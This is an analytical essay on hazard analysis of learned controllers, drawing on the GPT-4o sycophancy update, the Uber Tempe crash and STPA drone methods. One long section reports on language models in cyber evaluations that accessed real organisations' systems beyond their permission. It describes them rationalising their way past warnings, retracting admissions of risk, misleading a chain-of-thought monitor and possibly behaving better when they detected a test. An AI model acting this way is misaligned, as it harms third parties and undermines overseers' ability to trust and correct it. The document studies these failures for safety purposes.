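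If the combined reward was the specification, the diagnosis is reversed, because the specification was flawed and training followed it closely. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec and is liked by users. The update combined changes concerning user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

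This can happen even when no single signal is faulty. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours honesty with the first pair of weights and flattery with the second. It can favour flattery without anyone writing a rule for it or even giving user ratings the larger weight.

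OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, instead emphasizes that the company paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this account, the ratings measured the wrong thing, and the remedy is to measure long-term satisfaction. But if the problem was the balance between the signals, giving the ratings less weight might be enough. OpenAI calls its later explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model with one of the changes left out, which would be the best way to find out how much the ratings contributed.

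OpenAI's tests before the release had the same gap. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations concentrated on direct harms by malicious users, not on excessive praise of ordinary users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem that came from rewarding what users like. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

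OpenAI's rule against sycophancy never made it into the evaluations used to decide on a release, much as the Mars Polar Lander's restriction on touchdown data never reached the programmers. Either system could reasonably be called "wrongly specified" or "wrongly implemented", but it is more useful to find where the requirement got lost. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

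The quickest repairs restored the old version, so nobody had to find out whether the fault came from the ratings, the memory changes or the newer data. A company can do this only if it has an earlier version that behaved acceptably, and it loses any improvements from the update.

A written statement can also change after the fact. In its 2026 article, OpenAI writes that when training inadvertently teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, it treats the conflict as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Model Spec. For sycophancy, it changed the behaviour. If it decided in another case that the behaviour was better than the rule, it would rewrite the rule, and the fault would then be in the specification. An analyst can use the document to find that the behaviour and the statement disagree, but someone still has to judge which is right.

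OpenAI's explanation in terms of reward suggests a flaw in the control algorithm but doesn't prove one. A model that praises a bad business plan may have represented the plan as bad and praised it anyway. Training might also have caused it to represent the plan as good. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes evidence about which happened.

### When the world changes and the weights do not

The Handbook's third source of an inadequate algorithm is change or degradation over time. Leveson uses "asynchronous evolution" for cases where one part of a system changes without matching changes in the others. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4, but its inertial reference software stayed the same, and the rocket was lost on its first flight. The designers of embedded pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming.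 When doctors later began using the devices in children, the hazard analysis and the controls needed revision.

This source fits a trained network better than the other two because it applies no matter who wrote the rule. Weights don't wear out, but they continue to reflect what was true or desirable at the time of training. The dynamics model and the decision rule can therefore become outdated at the same time, and errors in one can hide errors in the other.

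Suppose a braking network learned to brake for readings with a likelihood ratio above 0.1, the right threshold for odds of 1:100 and a cost ratio of 1,000. The operator then moves the vehicle to a busier route, where the odds are 1:20, and lets passengers stand. Sudden braking can now injure them, so the cost ratio falls to 200. Both assumptions are out of date, but the product of odds and cost ratio is still 10, so 0.1 is still the right threshold. If engineers retrain the network on data from the new route but keep the old score, the threshold drops to 0.02, a fifth of the right value, and the vehicle brakes too readily, putting standing passengers at risk. Engineers who learn that a network's data are out of date should also check whether its score is.

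Knowledge and rules can also go out of date separately. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a hypothetical example of a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user Alice liked to meet her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant's process model correctly includes her new preference for video calls. The assistant still books restaurants and tries to talk her into going, because in training "meet in restaurants" and "meet where Alice prefers" had always led to the same bookings. Updating the process model wouldn't help, since it is already correct about what Alice prefers.

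Developers can partly compensate for a language model's old weights through its input. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. A model that gives the 2022 census figure as the current population violates the spec, because its knowledge is probably out of date, whereas a model that searches the web first complies. Here a decision rule, "look it up", compensates for a weakness in the process model. A system prompt can also compensate for an outdated or faulty rule. OpenAI used one this way on the Sunday before it withdrew the GPT-4o update. It reports that the new instructions reduced much of the harm, but it still replaced the weights. A braking network that receives only sensor readings has no comparable input.

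Intended behaviour also changes. OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec, which it usually writes to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models. When Guo and Wolfe compared models with the 2026 version, GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of the prompts and the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts don't reflect how often situations occur or how much they matter. They attribute the difference between the models mostly to real improvement, but expect some of it to come from changes to the Model Spec since the older models were trained. A model can therefore become less compliant without any change in its weights or in the world. Leveson's examples are about changes in the controlled process, but the Handbook's wording is broad enough to include a change in what people want.

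Letting the weights keep changing is not a safe solution either. In another game from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent learns continuously while it chops trees for reward. The trees grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes skilled, it usually cuts down the whole forest and earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good. The agent's progress made its rule of chopping as fast as possible outdated, and further learning corrected that rule only where the damage was reversible.

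### What the category tells an engineer to fix

Road vehicle standards avoid the question of authorship by using terms other than "flawed design". ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise although no component has broken. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, either of specification or of performance. An insufficiency of performance is a limit on what the technology can do that leads to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun shining into a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, refers to "output insufficiencies" of AI components, alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also extends the safety work to the data sets that developers use.

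These terms suit learned controllers because an output can be insufficient whether or not anyone designed the rule that produced it. But ISO 21448 still requires engineers to say what the specification is. If a car's network fails to brake for a pedestrian in a carnival costume, the specification was insufficient if nobody required the network to handle costumes, and the performance was insufficient if somebody did and the network can't do it. As with the shield-collecting agent, the answer depends on which document or data set the engineers count as the specification.

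STAMP's terms would distinguish a network that failed to detect the pedestrian from one that detected him and drove on, but neither standard's term does. An engineer who reads "insufficient performance" might install a better camera or add more pictures of people in costumes, but these changes would do little if the network's training score penalized unnecessary braking too heavily.

The label "flawed control algorithm" is still useful to an engineer when nobody wrote the algorithm. It means that better knowledge of the process is unlikely to be enough, and that the reward, the situations in training or the conditions of use need attention. The label doesn't identify which of these to change, so an analyst should also record what disagrees with what. If the reward conflicts with the intended behaviour, more training on the same reward won't help. If the reward is right but several rules satisfy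 it in training, engineers need situations in which those rules lead to different actions. If the rule was right when the network was trained, they need to find out what has changed since.

Misdiagnosing a controller's fault can lead to a fix that makes its behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a controller that plans with two learned parts, a transition model that predicts the results of its actions and a reward model that scores the predicted results. If the controller acts incompetently in new situations, a better transition model will probably help. But if the reward model is biased, better predictions can make the controller more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a chatbot whose reward favours agreement would flatter people more successfully if it could predict their reactions more accurately.

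## Telling the two flaws apart after an accident

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software identified objects in one stage and planned the car's movements in another, and it logged what the first stage passed to the second. In 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several of its language models had gained access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. A language model has no such stages to log, and the most readable record of its process model is text it generated itself.

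### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, built a timeline from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a system that combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The system gave each object a label, such as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "pedestrian", or "other" if the object was unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

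| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
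| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | One-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert, and a plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the car recorded no sensor failures. But the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could no longer work out that she was walking across the road. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

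These errors all belong to the process model. The wrong labels are errors in the state estimate, and the wrong paths come from the dynamics model. Dropping her earlier positions was a flaw in *update*, which fits the Handbook's case of a controller that receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it. Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted her path, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one of them would cross the road only from speeds it observed while the label stayed the same. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, which helps even if the label is wrong.

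The rule for delaying braking was part of the control algorithm. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking very abruptly. It then held off braking for one second to check the hazard and look for another path, or to let the operator take over. If it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits after that second, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

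Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The rule therefore compensated for a process model that its designers didn't fully trust. The rule also relied on the operator to watch the road. She spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone, and the software gave no alert when the delay began. As with the brake computer that assumes its last command worked, an analyst could classify the reliance on the operator as a false assumption about her or as part of the rule. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and traced several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

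### Correcting one stage and keeping the other

With this log, an investigator can correct one stage on paper and leave the other as it was. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. To stop within that distance, it had to brake at

$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 74} \approx 2.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This is well below the emergency threshold. If the software had predicted her path correctly by then, it could have stopped the car under its existing rules, without the one-second delay.

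Correcting only the rule would have helped less. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres from the woman, and at 43 mph it needed about 27 metres to stop with the hardest braking the software allowed. Braking at once would still have reduced the impact speed below the actual 39 mph, and might have given her time to get clear.

Volvo, which made the car, simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber's system had not switched it off. It would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements. The other three ended in impacts at less than 10 mph. However, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and its system detected pedestrians differently from Uber's, so the simulation changed the process model as well as the control algorithm. Uber's revised software also combined several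 changes, and Uber claimed that it would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

### What Anthropic told its models

Anthropic's July disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes exercises in which three models each had to find information hidden in a fictional company's systems. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could search. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, the models did have internet access, and they reached the systems of three real organisations.

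So all three models started with wrong information, which is the first source of a flawed process model in the Handbook's list. They differed in what they did once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system belonged to a real company. In two of them, it argued that the company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped because the company was real.
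- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date of 2026 looked staged to it, and went ahead.
- An unreleased research model ran tests and concluded that it was on a copy of the internet. Later, it recognised that its target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the models' false belief that the targets were part of the exercise, and considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. Nine days later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models'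 beliefs based only on what the models said they believed.

The September assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, that neither the beliefs nor the decision rule fully explains. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work, so the model carried on and reached a third party's system, which it believed was part of the exercise.

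### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

Anthropic's July account relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes between its actions. This text is not a reliable log of the process model. Uber's planning software acted on the label it received, but a language model doesn't have to act on what it has written, and it may leave out things that affect its actions. Anthropic cites evaluations of Mythos 5 and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues as evidence that the chain of thought doesn't always include all of a model's reasoning.

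To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic took each output the model had received during the incident and showed it, without the rest of the record, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated about 1 per cent that way. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

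This gap does not by itself show that the model reasoned badly, because the copies had not seen the statement that there was no internet access. Suppose this statement made a simulation a thousand times more likely than the real internet, and each output was twice as likely on the real internet. Ten independent outputs would then make the odds about even, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. But the outputs weren't independent, because a sufficiently good copy of the internet would have produced all of them.

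A second test is harder to explain this way. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it said yes in up to 88 per cent of its answers. This share fell to about 15 per cent within 200 actions and was near zero when the model took its most harmful step, even though signs that the internet was real had been accumulating. It rose to about 40 per cent after the software shortened the record to make room for more text. A process model that followed the evidence shouldn't change this way.

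The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or did less in only 7 per cent. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed.

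Written reasoning can also mislead a reader about what is happening. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. With the reasoning visible, it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other evidence, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a weak reason for trust when the model's honesty is in question.

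The internal measurements are not decisive in this case. Anthropic used the programs described earlier that translate activations into English. In 44 of the 234 actions (19 per cent) for which Mythos 5 had referred to a simulation, the translations contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the translations can include invented details. Some translations also described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may describe only the text.

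According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report on a later disclosure, Anthropic now stresses that a model's own explanations are not enough to reliably establish its motives. In one reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before the final confirmation. Reportedly, it expected another screen to appear first. If so, it had a false belief about how the form worked, which is an error in the dynamics model. Researchers could test this by stating on the page that the next click submits the form.

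### Replays with one fact changed

Anthropic ran tests of this kind on the three incidents from July. Researchers cut the record at a chosen point, changed something in it, and let the same model continue from there many times. This method doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its own behavior. It resembles giving two braking controllers the true odds of an obstacle, except that the researchers can change the model's belief only by changing the evidence for it.

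| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the target was on the public internet | 0% |
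| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Its reasoning starts by stating that the target is real | 0% |
| Research model | Its reasoning starts by stating that this is a simulation | 100% |

The percentages are comparable only within each model, because the researchers counted different actions for each. For the research model, "went on" means it hadn't backed off within ten actions.

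Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, and further evidence of this made no difference. That alone would suggest that it decided to go on despite a true belief. But it also said in 75 per cent of its answers that it had permission, and evidence that it didn't mostly stopped it, apart from some reading of pages and data. This suggests that it had a false belief about its permission. However, it considered permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays, and when the researchers asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It may have had no belief about permission until someone asked, in which case the flaw is a decision rule that doesn't check. Anthropic's account doesn't settle whether the flaw was a false belief or a missing check. A clear statement of what is off limits would help in both cases.

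Stronger signs of a real internet didn't change what Mythos 5 did. They did make it more likely to write that the target might be real, which it did in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11, at the point where it committed to its plan. Anthropic infers that awareness of possible harm isn't enough to deter the model, which would be a flaw in the control algorithm. But the model could have written that the target might be real while still treating this as very unlikely. When the researchers later asked it whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17 per cent of the replays with stronger signs and 10 per cent of those without, a difference too small to be reliable. The stronger signs may therefore have changed its belief much less than the rise from 11 to 88 per cent suggests.

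The plain statement that the target was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from following its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This result fits equally well with a model that keeps a false belief until the evidence against it is overwhelming and with one that accepts any risk of harm short of certainty. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent.

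The research model's behaviour depended much more clearly on what it took to be true, since one sentence at the start of its reasoning could make it stop or continue every time, depending on the sentence's content. This also shows that written reasoning can affect actions, at least when researchers insert it. But the replays undermine the most reassuring part of the July account, in which the model recognised a real company and stopped. It stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point in the record. A single run is only one of many possible continuations, so it can't show how the model usually behaves.

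How long ago the model received an instruction matters too. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if three of the model's own turns came in between, even though the reminder was still in the record. So an investigator who finds the right information in a model's input can't assume that it was still affecting what the model did.

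Replays don't reproduce a whole incident, because the model continues from misconduct that is already in the record. Anthropic therefore also built simulations that start from the beginning of the incident. In 150 runs of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, and the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 31 and 33 per cent of the time. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do if they believed the people affected were real.

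The same uncertainty applies to why newer models improved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a separate incident with Mythos 5, in a test where AISI deliberately gave the model internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. If they recognised a test, their state estimate explains the good behaviour.

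### What an investigator can establish

In Tempe, the NTSB could establish what the software had concluded about the woman at each moment and which rule it then applied. An investigator can also calculate that a correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have prevented the crash. The investigator can't tell from the log of labels why the classification kept changing, and finding out may require a closer look at the first stage. But the investigator knows which stage to examine and that the one-second delay needs a separate repair.

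For the language models, an investigator can establish what information Anthropic supplied, what the models did, and which changes to that information make them stop. This is enough to find that wrong information contributed to all three incidents. The research model provides the best evidence that a model kept a false belief without good reason. Fresh copies of it read 66 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real internet, compared with 31 per cent in its own reasoning, and it admitted some bias whenever the researchers asked. Nobody yet knows whether Mythos 5's belief was sincere. None of the three incidents clearly shows a model continuing while it believed both that its target was real and that it had no permission.

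The history of training also offers evidence of both flaws. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. That would be a flaw in the process model, much like wrong prior odds. But Anthropic also found that it could reduce biased reasoning with more training on tasks that teach a model appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward it for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 with this extra training had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

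Training a model to stop may therefore have changed how it interpreted evidence. If so, its beliefs depended partly on its goal, whereas in Uber's car the rule against unnecessary braking did not influence the labels. Or a model willing to stop may have less reason to write arguments for continuing, so its score improves even if its beliefs stay the same. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show both versions of the model the same evidence in a task where nothing depends on the answer, and compare the probability each assigns to the internet being real.

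## How hazard analysts handle learned controllers

Hazard analysts work before an accident happens, so they have no crash logs or incidents to study. They have to identify what a learned controller might do wrong and what would prevent it, often without access to its activations. Analysts who use STPA differ in how much of STAMP's distinction between control algorithm and process model they keep.

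To compare the analysts' methods, suppose that a trained network flies a delivery drone using lidar and other sensors, and that a supervisor on the ground can abort a landing. The unsafe control action is the network commanding a descent while a branch is below the drone. The analysts have to work out how this could happen and turn the answer into safety requirements.

### Keeping the two parts

The simplest approach is to describe a network the way STAMP describes any other controller. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as its understanding of how the controlled process works, based on its training and any later fine-tuning.

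This definition fits the dynamics model better than the state estimate. A network could learn in training how fast a loaded drone sinks, but not whether there is a branch below it now. Barrett and colleagues' glossary has a broader definition, covering all the beliefs a controller uses to make decisions. An analyst who relied on the narrower definition might forget to ask whether the network registers the branch.

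Barrett and colleagues study how people could lose control of a system that contains an AI. The controller in their analysis is therefore a human operator, and the AI is part of the process she controls. They exclude AI controllers from the study, so they don't apply their definition to one.

This choice affects how Barrett and colleagues classify an AI with the wrong goals. In one of their scenarios, an AI has goals its designers didn't intend and complies with commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. They record the cause as "Controller process model failure". The operator wrongly believes that the AI shares the intended goals, so she keeps it running when she should shut it down. Elsewhere they list the same goals under the controlled process, as a reason the AI doesn't carry out commands.

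The drone's network might likewise have learned to give too little weight to avoiding collisions. This is a flaw in the control algorithm if the analyst treats the network as the controller, but a flaw in the supervisor's process model if the analyst treats her as the controller, because she believes the drone will wait for a clear spot. Both classifications are correct, and they explain different unsafe control actions: the network's descent and the supervisor's failure to abort it. Engineers could address the first by retraining the network, and the second by showing the supervisor how much clearance the drone has and telling her when to abort. A reader who finds "flawed process model" in an analysis of an AI system therefore has to check whose process model it is.

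To try out their framework, Barrett and colleagues made up a case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor chats for bomb threats. In one scenario, training has taught the agent to value privacy highly, so it doesn't flag threats when flagging them would identify the people involved. Barrett and colleagues attribute this partly to the human operators, whose process model leaves out the consequences of the agent's privacy goal.

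Their classification is less clear in another scenario. An operator checks samples of the agent's work, miscalculates its error rate and then makes the wrong adjustment. They call this an inadequate control algorithm, although the operator's estimate of the error rate is a belief about the controlled process. So the distinction between control algorithm and process model is uncertain even for a human controller.

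Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply to this case, and many of its general scenarios were relevant. The framework gives analysts a list of beliefs about an AI that its operators should check, such as whether it behaves differently during tests and whether it is more capable than they think. But it doesn't help analysts find out what the AI itself believes. Barrett and colleagues think methods that examine an AI's internals are better suited to its development than to its operation, which is the phase they analyse.

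### Sorting by input and output

Analysts can postpone asking what is inside the controller. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, first sorts scenarios into four classes by what enters and leaves each part of the control loop.

| Class | General form | The descending drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller acts unsafely although an input correctly shows the situation | The lidar shows the branch, and the network commands a descent |
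| 2. Unsafe feedback | The feedback doesn't adequately show the situation | The lidar doesn't show the branch |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller doesn't give the command, but the process receives it | The motors receive an old command to descend that was delayed on the way |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The process doesn't receive the command, but behaves as if it had | The battery runs low, and the drone sinks without a command |

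These classes group causes differently from the Handbook's two lists. Thomas's method splits the sources of a flawed process model, putting misinterpreted feedback in class 1 with flawed decision rules, and wrong, late or missing feedback in class 2. An analyst can therefore classify the drone's descent without knowing whether the network failed to register the branch or registered it and descended anyway.

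The analyst has to decide whether the input "correctly shows" the situation. This is easy for a leg sensor that is either on or off, but harder for a lidar scan, because a branch may leave only a faint trace. The analyst could give the same scan to a person or another program. If they find the branch, the scenario belongs in class 1. If only an exceptionally good program could find it, the analyst has to judge how much the network ought to be able to detect, which doesn't require access to its activations.

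Thomas then looks for remedies before considering the inside of the controller. He demonstrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. The false signal from its legs belongs in class 2, and the shutdown belongs in class 1 because by then the sensor correctly indicated no contact.

For class 1, Thomas suggests a mechanical device that prevents the engines from stopping before the lander has landed, or a rule that the software must not stop them without an active indication of landing. He notes that the real software lacked this rule. For class 2, he suggests using the radar altimeter as a second source of information, or ignoring signals that last less than a set time. None of these remedies depends on the earlier dispute about whether the lander's process model or its control algorithm was flawed.

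He applies more detail only where it is needed. An analyst can ask experts on the system why the controller would make such a decision, which took less than 15 minutes in one real project. For more rigour, Thomas provides a general model of a controller with six parts:

- its responsibilities, including the end states it should bring about;
- its decision making, or control algorithm;
- its process model;
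- its interpretation of inputs, which updates the process model;
- its current state, such as a failure mode;
- its inputs.

This model gives the function *update* its own box and separates a controller's aims from its rules for pursuing them. But Thomas doesn't require analysts to use it. In the tutorial *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), he offers it to them "if you have trouble" and tells them to refine a scenario only if they haven't found a solution.

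The refinement is harder with a trained network. One typical answer from Thomas's experts is that the controller "is designed to default to" some action under certain conditions. Nobody designed the network's rule for descending, so its engineers may not know whether it has such a default and would have to run experiments to find out.

Class 2 scenarios remain manageable because sensors have specifications, and Thomas reasons backwards from them. If the lander's touchdown sensor worked as specified and indicated contact, the vibration must have exceeded a certain level. The analyst can then ask experts what could cause so much vibration in the air, and one answer is the legs unfolding. If the drone's lidar worked as specified and showed no object, none of its beams returned from the branch. Experts might answer that a thin branch can fit between two beams. An analyst can't reason backwards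 through the network like this, because no specification defines which inputs lead to a descent.

Thomas lists 14 projects that used his method, in fields including nuclear power, aviation and automated driving. He reports that in every project it found important scenarios that analysts had previously overlooked. He also acknowledges that it has more rules, takes longer to teach and may or may not take longer to carry out. The reported results are encouraging, but they are the developer's own summary and don't show how well the six-part refinement works on neural networks.

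### Testing the network phase by phase

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analyze controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. They argue that the control logic is spread throughout such a network, so analysts can't isolate the process behind a particular action. They therefore divide the controller's mission into phases, rather than the network into parts, and test the whole network in each phase.

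They demonstrate the method in a simulator with a small drone that has to deliver a package in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver the package within half a metre of its target. Its mission has three phases:

- take-off and flight to the forest;
- avoiding obstacles;
- descent and landing.

The researchers trained one network for the whole mission, over 20 million time steps, but evaluated the second phase separately. In these tests, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach the same distance on the other side. They scored it with a penalty for coming too close:

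$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{min}} - d}{d_{\text{min}}}$$

Here $d$ is the lidar-measured distance to the obstacle, and $d_{\text{min}}$ is the minimum separation. With a minimum of 0.25 metres, a drone 0.1 metres from the tree would score −3. Engineers can train a network on one combined score and then test it on a narrower one, as in this example.

The full method also includes tests with noisy, delayed or partly blocked sensors and with slow motors, but Senczyszyn and colleagues report results only for changes in the wind and the arrangement of the trees.

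| Wind speed (m/s) | Successful flights past one tree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees close together and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90 per cent of flights. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those in training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

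This conclusion is too generous. Even without wind, the drone passed closer to the tree than the minimum separation, which the researchers define as a hazard. The drone also flew only 20 times in each of the three situations whose flight paths they show. A drone that crashed on one flight in seven would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 flights without crashing. The fall from 100 to 55 per cent is still enough to show that wind is a problem.

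The tests don't show why the network fails. It may not register that the wind is pushing the drone sideways, or it may underestimate how far the drone will drift. Either would be a flaw in the process model. The network may instead predict the drift correctly but accept too small a margin, which would be a flaw in the control algorithm. Senczyszyn and colleagues write that they can find statistical links between conditions and failures, but that they still have a limited understanding of what causes the network's decisions.

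Their remedies nevertheless seem to address two separate flaws. Because the network had trained too little with disturbances, they added 3 million time steps of training at each wind level. Because it came too close to obstacles, they also added a proximity penalty to the reward. More training in wind could improve the network's dynamics model, while the penalty increases the incentive to keep its distance. Since they made both changes, they didn't have to decide which flaw caused which failure. They leave the results of the retraining to future work.

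Testing one phase at a time can also miss a fault that starts in an earlier phase. A test that started the Mars Polar Lander's software afresh at 100 metres would have shown a normal landing, because the false signal came earlier. A network with a memory could fail in the same way, for example if it recorded a landing site as clear during the approach and never updated that record. Analysts therefore need to run some tests of such a network over the complete mission.

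For the drone above the branch, an analyst would have to apply the same method to landing, varying the wind, branch size and lidar signal quality. This could show that the drone lands reliably only in light wind, or that it hits branches thinner than a certain size. Either finding would be enough to limit when or where the drone may land, even if nobody knew what caused the failures.

### Following the controller back to its training

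The network's behaviour depends on decisions that people made before it flew. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues object that an analyst who looks only at operation can't trace a failure to the data or the training.

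Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, a method that adds control loops for each stage of development, from preparing the data or simulator to training, evaluation and use. The developers are controllers in these loops, and their decisions can be unsafe control actions. Qi and colleagues applied the method to an automatic emergency brake controlled by a neural network. Their examples of unsafe control actions by developers include choosing the wrong training settings and writing an incomplete reward, which might leave out some of the brake's goals.

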